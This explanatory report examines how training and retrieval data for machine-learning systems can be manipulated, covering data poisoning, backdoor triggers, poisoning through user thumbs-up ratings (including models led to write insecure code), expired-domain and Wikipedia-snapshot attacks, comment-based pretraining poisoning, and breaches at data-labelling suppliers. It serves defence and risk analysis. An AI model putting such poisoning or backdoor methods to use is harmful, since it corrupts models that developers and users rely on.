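# Protecting the Data That Machine-Learning Systems Learn From and Read Against Manipulation by Third Parties

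## What data does a machine-learning system take in, and who can change it?

In machine learning, a computer derives the rules for a task from examples, instead of a person writing them out. The result is a model, which applies those rules to new cases. Spam filters, fraud checks at banks and chatbots all work this way. In 2022 guidance, ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, called data the "800 lb. Gorilla" in such a system. Few organisations produce all of their own data. Collecting data and training models are expensive, so many hire outside firms to do some or all of the work, and others gather data from their users or the open web.

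Anyone who can change the data a machine-learning system takes in may change what the system does. This is a premise of *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, and it makes protecting these systems different from ordinary computer security. A conventional program follows its code, which a reviewer can read line by line, whereas a model's behaviour comes from the examples it learns from, called its training data. These include any later examples that adapt it to a special task and any ratings that people give its answers. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) note in *AI Integrity* that security tools can flag altered code, but an attacker's examples leave no obvious trace in the finished model.

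### How a model learns from records

In an invented example, a roads authority pays 50 contractors to mend roads. It cannot afford to inspect every repair, so it uses a model to choose which ones to inspect. The model learned from 20,000 repair records, 400 from each contractor, and from inspection results that the authority's staff entered. The contractors uploaded their records through a contractor portal, a website or tool that outside firms or workers use to submit records, labels or files. The contractors benefit when their repairs aren't inspected, because an inspector who finds a bad repair can make them redo it.

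The technique is supervised learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides it into a training stage, in which an algorithm fits a model to examples with labels, and a deployment stage, in which the model makes predictions about new cases without labels. For the roads authority, an example is a repair record with the inspector's finding, "sound" or "defective", as its label.

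Logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, multiplies each item in the record (age of the road, thickness of the asphalt, days of rain that week) by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability of a defect. The learning algorithm compares that probability with the inspector's finding and calculates a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The usual loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the true answer. If the inspector found a defect, the loss is 2.30 for a model that predicted a defect with probability 0.1, and 0.51 for one that predicted it with probability 0.6. The algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss over all 20,000 examples, and repeats this until the average stops falling. Large models have billions of weights, but they learn mostly through the same kind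 of correction.

This procedure does not check whether a record is true. A thickness that a contractor made up affects the weights exactly as a real measurement would. Each record counts for one twenty-thousandth of the average, so one contractor's 400 records count for 2 percent.

### One record's path

After a crew fills a pothole, somebody at the firm enters the place, date, material and thickness in the portal, with a remark and a photograph. The portal sends the record to a database, perhaps on a hosting company's servers, and a cleaning script then drops duplicates, converts units and fills in missing values. An inspector visits the site and enters a finding, which becomes the label. An authority that wanted the photographs labelled might pay an outside firm to do it. An engineer copies the records and labels into a training set and trains the model on it. The model then scores next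 month's records, which arrive through the same portal.

Different people can alter the record at each of these steps: staff in the firm's office, whoever administers the portal or the hosting company's machines, the author of the cleaning script, the inspector, and the engineer. The script is easy to forget, and changing one line of it can alter all 20,000 records at once.

The contractor's data also enters the system in two roles, because the model learns from the old records and only reads the new ones to score them. Ingested data means all the data a system takes in, whether to learn from or to read while in use. Chatbots also use data in both roles. Many of them look up company documents or web pages while composing an answer, and anyone who edits those sources can change the answer without retraining the model.

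### Who can write to each kind of source

Sources of data differ in who can write to them, and that goes a long way towards settling which safeguards make sense.

| Kind of source | Who can write to it | What the owner knows about the writers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own staff | Employees with the right login | Name, role, employment record | Inspection results |
| Contractors | Outside firms and workers under contract | The firm, but often not the person typing | Repair records, labels from a labelling firm |
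| Semi-public | A large, lightly vetted group | An email address, or less | A registration portal, a document that people share by link, a feedback button |
| Public | Anyone who can publish or edit a web page | Usually nothing | Websites, online encyclopedias |

The table ranks access, which doesn't show whether the people who have it are honest. The roads authority knows from a contract which 50 firms may submit records, but a dozen people at each firm may share one login, and the authority has met none of them. Contractors are also more likely than a stranger on the web to have a reason to care about this model and some idea of what goes into it.

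Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning attacks difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs control over the training process. That seems right for a bank that trains only on its own ledgers, but it is much less reassuring where outsiders routinely supply the training data. ODNI warns that some pipelines give malicious actors legitimate access by design, and the authority's portal would be one such pipeline.

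In all the real cases that Vassilev and colleagues list, the data came through sources open to large groups. In 2016 Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to skew Gmail's spam filter. On VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, somebody submitted many near-copies of one family of ransomware so that the system would misclassify the family. All of these systems kept learning after release, so new inputs soon became training data.

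The roads authority would run the same risk if it retrained on each year's records. It also gets no labels for repairs that the model passes over, because nobody inspects them. If the model wrongly scores one firm's work as safe, the authority never collects the evidence that would correct the error.

### Integrity, confidentiality and truth

Computer security has three traditional aims: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Availability means that the system works when people need it. The other two are easy to confuse, but *Integrity in Automated Information Systems* (Mayfield, Roskos and colleagues, 1991), a report for the US National Computer Security Center, distinguishes them by the direction in which information flows. Confidentiality restricts the flow out of stored data, and integrity restricts the flow into it. If somebody leaks the 20,000 repair records to a newspaper, confidentiality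 has failed but the model is no worse. Quietly changing an inspection result violates integrity and may make the model worse, even though no secret has got out.

*SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attackers who cooperate, reports that one attacker can tamper with training data so that the model memorises more of it, which helps another attacker work out whether a given record was in the training set.

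Data integrity has a narrow and a wide meaning. In the narrow sense, given in NIST's *data integrity* glossary entry, it means that nobody has altered the data without authorisation in storage, during processing or in transit. False data therefore has integrity in this sense if nobody has altered it since it was written. IADC Lexicon's *Data Integrity*, a glossary entry for the drilling industry, reproduces an industrial security standard's note that the term concerns the constancy of the values, not the information they represent or the trustworthiness of their source.

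Mayfield and colleagues use the wide meaning of "data integrity", which also requires data to match the world, as a stock list should match the goods on the shelf. The narrow meaning is more useful for choosing safeguards, because it separates the question of whether anyone altered a record from the question of whether the record was true to begin with. Under the narrow meaning, though, a supplier's promise to "protect data integrity" may cover less than the buyer thinks.

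### Data poisoning, and ordinary mistakes

Data poisoning means adding, altering or removing training data to change how a model behaves. Vassilev and colleagues classify poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal.

Availability poisoning aims to make the model worse for everybody. If a contractor managed this, the authority's choice of which repairs to inspect would become closer to random. A firm whose work deserves frequent inspection would benefit, but it would benefit more from a targeted error. Targeted poisoning changes the model's predictions for a few chosen cases, such as one firm's repairs or those on one stretch of road, and leaves the rest unchanged.

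A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. The model might score repairs sensibly in general but score them as safe whenever the remarks field contains a certain odd phrase. Vassilev and colleagues point out that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over data both in training, to plant the behaviour, and in use, to set it off. That is a serious obstacle for many attackers, but a contractor can control the data at both stages through the same portal.

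These aims differ in how visible they are. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained three older kinds of classifier on 8,000 small images of handwritten digits and, separately, on 8,000 of clothing. When they gave a random 20 percent of the digits wrong labels, the accuracy of logistic regression fell from 90 to 83 percent, though a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) lost less than one point. For the backdoor, they stamped a small white square on 5, 10 or 20 percent of the images and relabelled those as one fixed class. Across all the runs, the models put between 96.7 and 100 percent of stamped test images into that class. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only slightly, by at most 3.3 points on clothing and about 1.2 on digits.

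So a good score on an ordinary test is poor evidence that a model has no backdoor. The experiment is weaker evidence of what a roads contractor could do. Its lowest poisoning rate was 5 percent, while one firm controls 2 percent of the records, although Banerjee and Aarne cite a finding that 250 documents were enough to poison language models. Khan and Abusaqer also chose the labels of the images they stamped, whereas a contractor could not choose the labels because the authority's staff enter the inspection results. An attack in which the attacker does not control the labels is called clean-label poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues consider clean-label backdoors more realistic, but say they typically require more poisoned examples.

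Much wrong training data is accidental, as when a gauge slips out of calibration or a clerk misreads a form. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists low-quality data separately from poisoning because it is not an intentional attack, and according to a July 2026 article on the legal site Mondaq, the two also differ in investigation, legal analysis and remedy. The authority can send better instructions to a contractor who misunderstood the form, but if the contractor lied, it has to recheck everything the firm ever submitted.

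Drift, the natural movement of the world away from the training data, and attacks are harder to tell apart than to define, because the training algorithm treats both alike. NSA's rule of thumb is that slow change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack. The rule looks weak because one of NSA's own examples of drift, a switch of units from miles to kilometres, is abrupt, and a patient contractor could gradually distort its figures over several years.

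A better way to tell manipulation from mistakes may be to see whether the false data changes in response to checks. If the authority starts to reject implausible thicknesses, a faulty gauge will keep producing them, while a dishonest firm will learn to report figures just inside the limit. Mayfield and colleagues anticipated this in 1991, warning that any tolerance for mismatch must not let an attacker proceed in steps smaller than the tolerance.

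### Break-ins, stolen accounts and false reports

Deliberately false data can reach the authority's training set in three ways, and a safeguard against one may do nothing to stop the others.

Someone without permission may change the data. For example, an outsider could break into the database and change "defective" to "sound" for 200 repairs. This breaches data integrity in the narrow sense, and the usual remedies apply. The authority can limit who may write to the database. It can also store a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and check the files against these hashes before training.

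An attacker may also take over an account that has the right to submit records. Someone who steals a firm's password can upload false records, which the portal accepts and logs under the firm's name. Later hash checks will still pass, because the portal computed the hash from the false record when it arrived. The authority has to strengthen identity checks at login, where the failure occurred, and it can also let each firm review the records submitted under its name.

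The firm itself may also lie. It is an authorised source, meaning a person or organisation with permission to submit data, whether or not the data is true. Only the right people have the password, and the provenance, the record of where the data came from and who handled it, is complete and accurate. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cautions that hashes and digital signatures verify data only against its source, so they do not detect changes made before the source released it. To catch the lie, the authority has to compare the submitted record with something the firm does not control, such as an inspector's findings or the asphalt supplier's delivery notes.

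Mayfield and colleagues ranked the goals of integrity from easiest to hardest: keeping unauthorised people out, matching data to the world, and stopping authorised users from making improper changes. On the last goal, they wrote that absolute integrity is impossible and that an organisation can only reduce the risk. Their example was an employee who is authorised to transfer company funds and does so fraudulently. The stolen account is hard to place in this ranking, because the thief is an unauthorised user whom the system treats as authorised. It is also hard to identify in practice. If the roads authority finds 30 implausible records under one firm's name, it does not yet know whether someone stole the firm's account or the firm itself cheated, and the firm will presumably claim theft.

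## How can data from contractors and semi-public portals be manipulated?

Public failures since 2023 at companies that supply training data to AI developers are the best evidence of what can happen to contractors' data before it reaches a model. Most of these companies hire people to write, rate or label examples for developers such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. Where outsiders gained access or could have, the published evidence shows that they stole data or could have changed it. The people known to have put in false data were the suppliers' own workers, usually because they were paid for junk too.

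### Open links, shared logins and leftover access

In June 2025 the news site Business Insider found that Scale AI, a large data-labelling company, kept project files for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Ticong (2025), in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, reports that the journalists reviewed thousands of pages across 85 documents containing instructions, training data and other project material. At least seven were confidential manuals on the weaknesses of Google's chatbot Bard and how contractors should address them. Meta's files included labelled audio clips for speech training. Visitors could also edit some of the documents.

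An editable labelling manual may be a worse weakness than an editable data file. Somebody who changes a labelling rule, rather than a single label, can make hundreds of honest workers produce the same error from their own accounts. A supervisor who compares the workers' labels won't detect the error, because the labels will agree.

Ticong does not say which documents strangers could edit or mention anyone altering one, so the Scale AI case shows only that alteration was possible. Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing from the systems it manages.

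Shared logins can also let the wrong people submit records. If twelve office workers at a paving firm use one password, the firm can't shut out one of them without changing it for the other eleven, so it probably won't bother. A clerk who leaves for a rival can then keep submitting records. A whole firm can likewise keep its access after its contract ends if nobody closes the account. Such an account is useful to a thief because it has no regular user who might notice strange entries.

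### From a security scanner to a data vendor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers. In spring 2026 it suffered a breach that started in two pieces of third-party software. In the first, the attackers used credentials that the owner thought it had cancelled.

That first piece was Trivy, a free scanner that looks for security flaws in other software. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, reports in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated build system in late February and took an access token, which works like a password for programs. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it missed some. On 19 March the attackers used the access they still had to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also moved 76 of the 77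 version labels of a companion tool to malicious code, so projects that relied on those labels ran it without changing anything on their side. The code stole passwords and keys and then ran the normal scan, so users saw the output they expected.

LiteLLM, the second piece, is an open-source library that connects programs to AI services from many companies. Its chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that their release system ran Trivy as a security check without fixing which version it used. All steps of the release shared one environment, so the malicious scanner could read the credentials for publishing LiteLLM itself. On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public store of software for the Python programming language, where they stayed for about 40 minutes. These also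 harvested credentials. (Some press reports and a lawsuit against Mercor date the release to 27 March.)

Mercor confirmed on 31 March that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. The intruders reportedly got in with a stolen credential for Mercor's private network, according to *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), a bulletin named after the group behind the Trivy attack. The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to hold about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and video interviews and identity documents.

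It remains unclear how much of the gang's claim is true. Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about it (*Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026). Mint reports that the company's spokesperson also would not comment on whether anyone had accessed or misused customer and contractor data.

Meta stopped work with Mercor indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), which cited reporting by Wired. OpenAI investigated but did not pause its projects. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reported that a Meta spokesperson later confirmed the pause to the Wall Street Journal, and counted at least seven class-action lawsuits. In July, Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026) reported that Mercor had lost Meta's business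 because of the breach, but that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still customers and investors were discussing doubling its valuation.

All of these accounts describe intruders copying data, and none reports that they changed any ratings or examples. Nobody outside Mercor can rule out changes, because the company has not publicly described the permissions that determine whether a stolen credential allows writing as well as reading. A customer that had hashed its files before the breach could check those files for changes, but it would have no earlier hashes for data that Mercor had not yet delivered.

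It makes sense that a gang like Lapsus$ would steal data rather than poison it. Ransom and theft pay far better and take less skill, which is why Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated criminals off their list of likely attackers on the integrity of AI systems. But the theft could help someone else poison data later. The Next Web reports that the breach may have exposed how Mercor's customers select and label their data. Banerjee and Aarne argue that insiders have an advantage in poisoning because they can study a developer's filters and craft data to pass them. A buyer of the stolen files might gain some of that advantage, though this is speculation and there's no report of anyone using the files this way.

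The number of victims is also uncertain. The security firm CloudSEK estimated in August that the March attack had affected 2,500 organisations, but SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) describes this figure as reconstructed exposure that still needs independent verification.

LiteLLM was compromised a second time in October 2026. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traces the compromise to May, when the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. Staff noticed and removed the file but never cancelled the key. In October an attacker used it to take control of LiteLLM's code repositories, and on 21 October released a malicious version that stayed on PyPI for about two hours. The security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000. Within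 four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen logins for Amazon's cloud service. No organisation has publicly confirmed a breach caused by this release.

LiteLLM acknowledges that in the October attack its own release system built, signed and published the malicious version. The digital signature was genuine, so a customer who checked it would have found nothing wrong. Hash checks on records from a stolen portal account would pass for the same reason.

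### Workers who submit junk for pay

The clearest evidence of false data at a supplier comes from "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI programme in which contractors with expertise in various fields were supposed to help train Google's AI systems. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises what the magazine Inc. found in internal documents it obtained, which cover March 2023 to April 2024. Contributors flooded the programme with gibberish, incorrect information and text written by ChatGPT, which the documents called spam, and many were paid for it anyway.

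Inc. describes weak safeguards at Scale. Some tasks required advanced degrees, but a former manager who reviewed contributors' work said that nobody verified the degrees or ran background checks. The manager also recalled Scale assigning 800 spammers to one team at once. Some workers whom Scale caught returned by using a VPN, which hides where a connection comes from. Scale's memos proposed excluding or removing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela, which would have shut out honest workers there without stopping people who used a VPN.

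A Scale spokesperson said that the story was full of inaccuracies, and that the documents showed safeguards that caught spam before any data reached customers. Both accounts can be partly right, since a company can receive a lot of junk and remove most of it. The documents and the former workers support the claim that false data entered Scale's systems, but how much of it, if any, was used to train a Google model is not public.

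Contractors who have a chatbot do their work are a newer version of the same problem. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that several contractors had lost their work on OpenAI projects for this reason. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which covers Cox's report, adds that a single project could involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to one document, and that a worker said colleagues used AI "all the time". Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, which replied that its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

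Workers say it is easy to avoid being caught using AI. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* summarises New Scientist interviews with paid AI trainers. One, under the name Alice, said that only the most careless get caught, because a worker can tell the chatbot to avoid its usual style. Another used AI against the rules and was later promoted to a job catching others who did.

These people wanted the money or were afraid of losing it, and none seem to have wanted to change a model, so their junk does not count as data poisoning. Without that aim, many unconnected workers mostly make different errors, so much of the effect cancels out, although many answers would be skewed the same way if workers used the same chatbot.

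One contractor comes closer to deliberate poisoning. This person, who has trained models for several firms, told Cox anonymously that they either chose answers at random or purposely picked the worst one, and doubted that it made much difference. Suppose that honest raters always prefer the better of two answers and that 10 percent of ratings come from people like this contractor. If those people choose at random, the better answer wins 95 percent of comparisons and loses 5 percent, a margin of 90 points. If they always choose the worse answer, the margin is 80 points. The margin would be 100 points with only honest raters, so choosing the worse answer does twice as much damage as choosing at random, though neither habit teaches the model anything that benefits the rater.

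### Sabotage, infiltration and bribery

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a contractor deliberately poisoning training data to make a model behave in a chosen way. The closest case is that of the anonymous rater, which rests on one person's account and involves no target or measured effect.

Insiders carried out the confirmed sabotage. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, acknowledged that an intern had interfered with the training of some of its models, according to Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training*, though few details are public. In Beijing, an algorithm engineer was imprisoned for deleting 89 terabytes of his company's models and training data. OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives his motive as freeing server space for his own use. Deletion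 on that scale is hard to miss because it stops the company's projects. Neither case shows that anyone altered training examples to steer a model.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that labellers don't do this. The backdoor experiment in the previous section showed that a planted behaviour can leave ordinary test scores almost unchanged, and a supplier that found one would have commercial reasons not to disclose it. If reviewers at Bulba Experts could not keep up with people who submitted gibberish, they were also unlikely to spot someone who deliberately slanted five answers in every 100 and did careful work on the rest.

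An attacker could probably have been hired easily, since a programme without background checks doesn't screen out people working for a rival company or a foreign government. Attackers could also have bribed existing workers, and Scale's open files would have helped with that too. Ticong reports that the spreadsheets listed thousands of contractors' personal email addresses and marked some workers as "cheating" and others as "mistakenly banned". These labels could have helped an attacker find people who might bend the rules or resent the company.

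Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely attackers. They name ideology, recruitment by a foreign state and personal grievance as motives, and severe legal consequences as a deterrent. The insiders they consider are employees of AI developers. A labeller who works from another country, under an unverified name and for a few weeks, knows less about the system but has much less to lose. The worst likely outcome for the labeller is a closed account, and some people open another, as the Bulba workers did. A developer can try to pass some of this risk to the supplier by contract, but it still won't know from the contract who is doing the work.

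### Ratings from ordinary users

Chatbots often show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Some developers train later versions of the model on these ratings, so anyone with an account can contribute to the training data. Banerjee and Aarne say that poisoning the later stages of training generally takes an insider, because most of the data used there is private, but they treat these ratings as an exception.

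Developers have usually considered manipulation through user ratings a small risk, assuming that ordinary users can only rate answers, not write them, and that one user's ratings have little effect among everyone else's. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions on two small open models with about seven billion weights each.

They mostly used a training method that works from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The loss for one rated answer is

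1 − σ(f·β·(r − z)),

where f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and r is the natural logarithm of the answer's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. The term z measures how far the model's answers to that prompt have shifted overall, β is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. After a thumbs-up the loss falls as r rises, so training makes the answer more likely. The formula has no term for whether the answer is true or for who clicked.

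The attack relies on the randomness in a model's answers. The attacker words a question so that the model sometimes gives a false answer, then rates the false answers up and the true ones down. This works best when the model's answers are mixed, because the attacker needs some false answers to reward, and training can't make them more frequent if the model already gives them every time.

In the main experiment, Hillel and colleagues included 200 such ratings in a training set of 2,000 that otherwise contained ordinary feedback. The false ratings supported claims about an invented animal. Before training, the model chose the false statement in 5 percent of multiple-choice questions about this animal. Afterwards it did so in 51 or 65 percent, depending on the version of the attack. For fake financial news, the rate rose from 34 to about 81 percent. With only 100 false ratings among 10,000 ordinary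 ones, the rate for fake news was still 73 percent. The models' scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

Multiple-choice questions, however, make the attack look more effective than it is in normal use, because users usually ask open questions. On open questions, the model went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the fake news, even when 40 percent of the training set was false. It gave false answers only when the set of 10,000 contained 5,000 false ratings, and then in 16 percent of cases. A second training method, which learns from pairs of answers, produced much weaker effects: 11 percent on multiple-choice questions and 5 percent on open ones.

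Insecure program code was the exception: when the attackers rewarded code that switches off a routine check on a website's identity, the trained model wrote such code in 60 percent of its open-ended answers. This is probably because the model could already write this code and training only had to make it do so more often, whereas the invented animal was new to it. If so, developers should worry more about users reinforcing bad behavior a chatbot is already capable of than about users teaching it made-up facts.

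The experiment simulated a single attacker's clicks on small models, not on a live service. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial developers may filter ratings in ways that outsiders can't evaluate. But they also found that GPT-5, a far larger model, could be prompted to give the false answer 43 percent of the time, so the first half of the attack seems to carry over to big models. It is still unclear whether the second half does, though other experiments with poisoned human ratings are relevant to that question.

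The roads authority has no chatbot, but it could accidentally expose its model to the same kind of manipulation if it added a "dispute this score" button to the portal and used the disputes when it retrained the model. A dishonest firm could then skew the model by disputing every score, whether or not the model was wrong.

### The same routes at the roads authority's portal

Unlike the data workers, a paving firm cares what the model decides, because it saves money each time the model fails to flag one of its bad repairs.

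The simplest lie a dishonest firm can tell is to overstate the thickness of its asphalt. Suppose a model uses only whether a repair is "thick" or "thin". The other 49 firms submit 19,600 honest records, half thick and half thin, and inspectors find defects in 5 percent of the thick repairs and 40 percent of the thin ones. The dishonest firm lays thin asphalt on all 400 of its repairs but reports every one as thick, and inspectors find defects in 160 of them. The data now contains 10,200 repairs marked "thick", 650 of them defective, so the model learns a defect rate of about 6.4 percent for thick repairs instead of 5 percent.

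The false records have hardly changed the model. The firm benefits later, when the model reads the same false figure for the firm's next repair and predicts a 6.4 percent chance of a defect, although the true chance is 40 percent. The inspectors' findings work against the firm here because they contradict its records. If the model's data also included which firm submitted each record, the model would soon learn to give less weight to this firm's records.

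The firm would do better if it could corrupt the labels. If an inspector were bribed to label those 160 defective repairs "sound", the contradiction would disappear and the next round of training would reinforce the falsehood. If the authority pays an outside company to label its photographs, the person to bribe may be a low-paid temporary worker whom nobody at the authority could name.

The three kinds of failure from the previous section would leave different traces.

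| Kind of failure | How it could happen at the portal | What the authority would find |
|---|---|---|
| Someone without permission changes the data | Malicious code in a library that the portal uses gives an outsider access to the database | Stored records that differ from the firms' own copies, and failed hash checks if the intruder could not replace the hashes too |
| Someone takes over an account | A thief uses a password from an infected office computer, or an account that stayed open after its contract ended | Valid logins and hash checks that pass, but repairs that the firm's crews don't recognise |
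| An authorised source lies | The firm overstates thickness, or pays an inspector or labeller | Valid logins, hash checks that pass, and a firm that stands by its figures until someone challenges them |

The last two rows are the hard ones to tell apart, as with the 30 implausible records that the firm blames on a thief. A login from an unfamiliar place is only weak evidence for the firm's story, because a dishonest firm can use a VPN as easily as Scale's banned workers did. The direction of the errors may be more informative. A rival who broke into the account would presumably want the firm to look bad, so if the figures make its repairs look better than they are, the firm is a likelier suspect. Even then, the culprit may be a crew leader hiding his own poor work from his employer, in which case the firm is sincere when it denies the fraud.

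## How can outsiders manipulate the public data that developers collect?

Anyone can publish on the web, but a page enters a training set only if a developer collects it and keeps it after cleaning. This makes poisoning a model harder for an outsider than for a dishonest contractor, whose records go straight into the training set. Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an outsider could get false examples in. They found two routes, neither of which requires a break-in, and later work on poisoning web data builds on theirs.

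### Web addresses that change hands

A collection of several hundred million images is expensive to store and send, and publishing copies raises copyright and privacy problems. Compilers therefore often publish only a list of the images' web addresses and captions, and developers download the images themselves. LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images from 2021, works this way. A developer who uses it two years later gets whatever is at those addresses by then, which may not be what the compilers saw.

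Domain names are registered for short terms. When an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and put different pictures at the old addresses. The new owner can't change the captions, because they are stored in the dataset's list of image addresses.

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain name in ten image datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a name as expired if all four lookups failed, and then checked which expired names were for sale and at what price. Buying enough of these names to control at least 0.01 percent of the images in each dataset would have cost no more than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. Older datasets had a larger share of expired names, but COYO-700M already contained some on the day of its release, because compiling it had taken nearly a year.

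An attacker can exploit expired domain names only if people still download the datasets that list them. The researchers bought six expired names from each dataset, logged the requests, and returned an error message instead of an image. After discarding traffic that didn't look like dataset downloads, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

Researchers tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M. For each picture they wanted mislabeled, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset, and trained a model that matches pictures to words. The model mislabeled six out of ten target pictures. In a second test, a filter meant to catch obscene images flagged about nine out of ten of the harmless pictures they targeted.

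Nobody seems to have used this route in a real attack. Carlini and colleagues (2023) searched two of the datasets for domain names that had changed both owner and content since release, and the only match belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. Hershkovitz's *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026) lists "manipulations" of Wikipedia and LAION among real cases of poisoning, but the 2023 study altered neither.

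The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only on datasets that lack standard integrity protection. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked it. Maintainers of six of the datasets have since published hashes that downloaders can check. Three large datasets released after the paper first circulated had no such hashes.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

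The second route suits sites that anyone can edit but where false edits don't last. Wikipedia is the main example, since its volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, often within minutes. Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk, on its live site. At the time of the study, developers instead trained on full copies of the English edition, which Wikipedia published on the 1st and 20th of each month. If Wikipedia makes a copy before a volunteer undoes a false edit, the edit stays in that copy permanently.

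Copying Wikipedia took nearly a day, and the software went through the articles in a fixed order, so an attacker could work out roughly when it would reach a given page. Carlini and colleagues could predict this time to within about 30 minutes in most cases. From 18 months of edit history, they also found that about 32 percent of corrections took more than an hour. Without making any edits themselves, they used these findings to estimate that a well-timed false edit would get into the English copy 6.5 percent of the time.

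The researchers don't expect anyone to poison the full 6.5 percent of Wikipedia, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts. Smaller editions looked more vulnerable. In 22 of 35 other languages the success rate was higher than in English, and the median was 8.2 percent. Copying a small edition takes less time and proceeds more regularly, so the timing is easier to predict. Developers of multilingual models also rely more on Wikipedia than developers of English models do.

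Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day and applying the volunteers' corrections before release. They estimated that volunteers undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90 percent within a day. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

Wikipedia also makes up a smaller share of training data than it used to. It supplied more than 75 percent of the words used to train BERT, a Google language model from 2018. In Dolma 3, a recent open collection for training language models, it accounts for 0.067 percent of the documents. Nearly all the rest come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages with roughly two billion pages in each release.

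### Comments on other people's pages

An outsider could reach that much larger archive by posting comments under other people's articles. In July, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* how often such a comment would end up in a training set. They also addressed how much planted text survives a developer's cleaning, a question the 2023 study had left open.

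Their estimate is the product of the chances of passing each step. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4 percent. Of the comments they planted in archived pages, 71.9 percent survived the conversion from web page to plain text. Of the remaining pages, 5.5 percent passed all three filters from Dolma 3. The overall chance is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 percent.

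Earlier work found that 250 poisoned documents could be enough to plant a backdoor. At a success rate of 0.13 percent, getting 250 pages into the training set takes roughly 190,000 attempts (250 ÷ 0.0013).

| Step | Share that passes | Pages remaining, starting from 190,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | 4,645 |
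| The page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 1,338 |
| The page passes as English | 40.4% | 540 |
| The page scores high enough for quality | 47.1% | 255 |

Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section, so the attacker's software would visit 190,000 pages to post about 6,500 comments. Only about 23 percent of the pages with comments let people post without an account. An attacker who used only those would have to search more than 800,000 pages to post as many comments, a scale that automated spam already reaches.

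At the roads authority, by contrast, a firm that uploads 250 false records gets all 250 into the training set unless the cleaning script drops some.

The filters score whole pages, so a false comment under a good article passes along with the article. For the same reason, better wording hardly helps the comment pass. When Graf and colleagues had a language model revise the comments over several rounds to get past the filters, their survival rate did not rise significantly.

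The real chance could be lower for several reasons. For ethical reasons, the researchers tested posting only on private copies of WordPress, not on live sites. WordPress runs 85 percent of the pages with comments, and the copies had settings that allowed anonymous posts. Spam filters and moderators on real sites would stop some of the comments. The cleaning steps come from one open collection, and commercial developers may filter differently. The comments averaged 37.5 words, while the 250-document result came from much longer documents, so 250 comments would probably not be enough to have the same effect.

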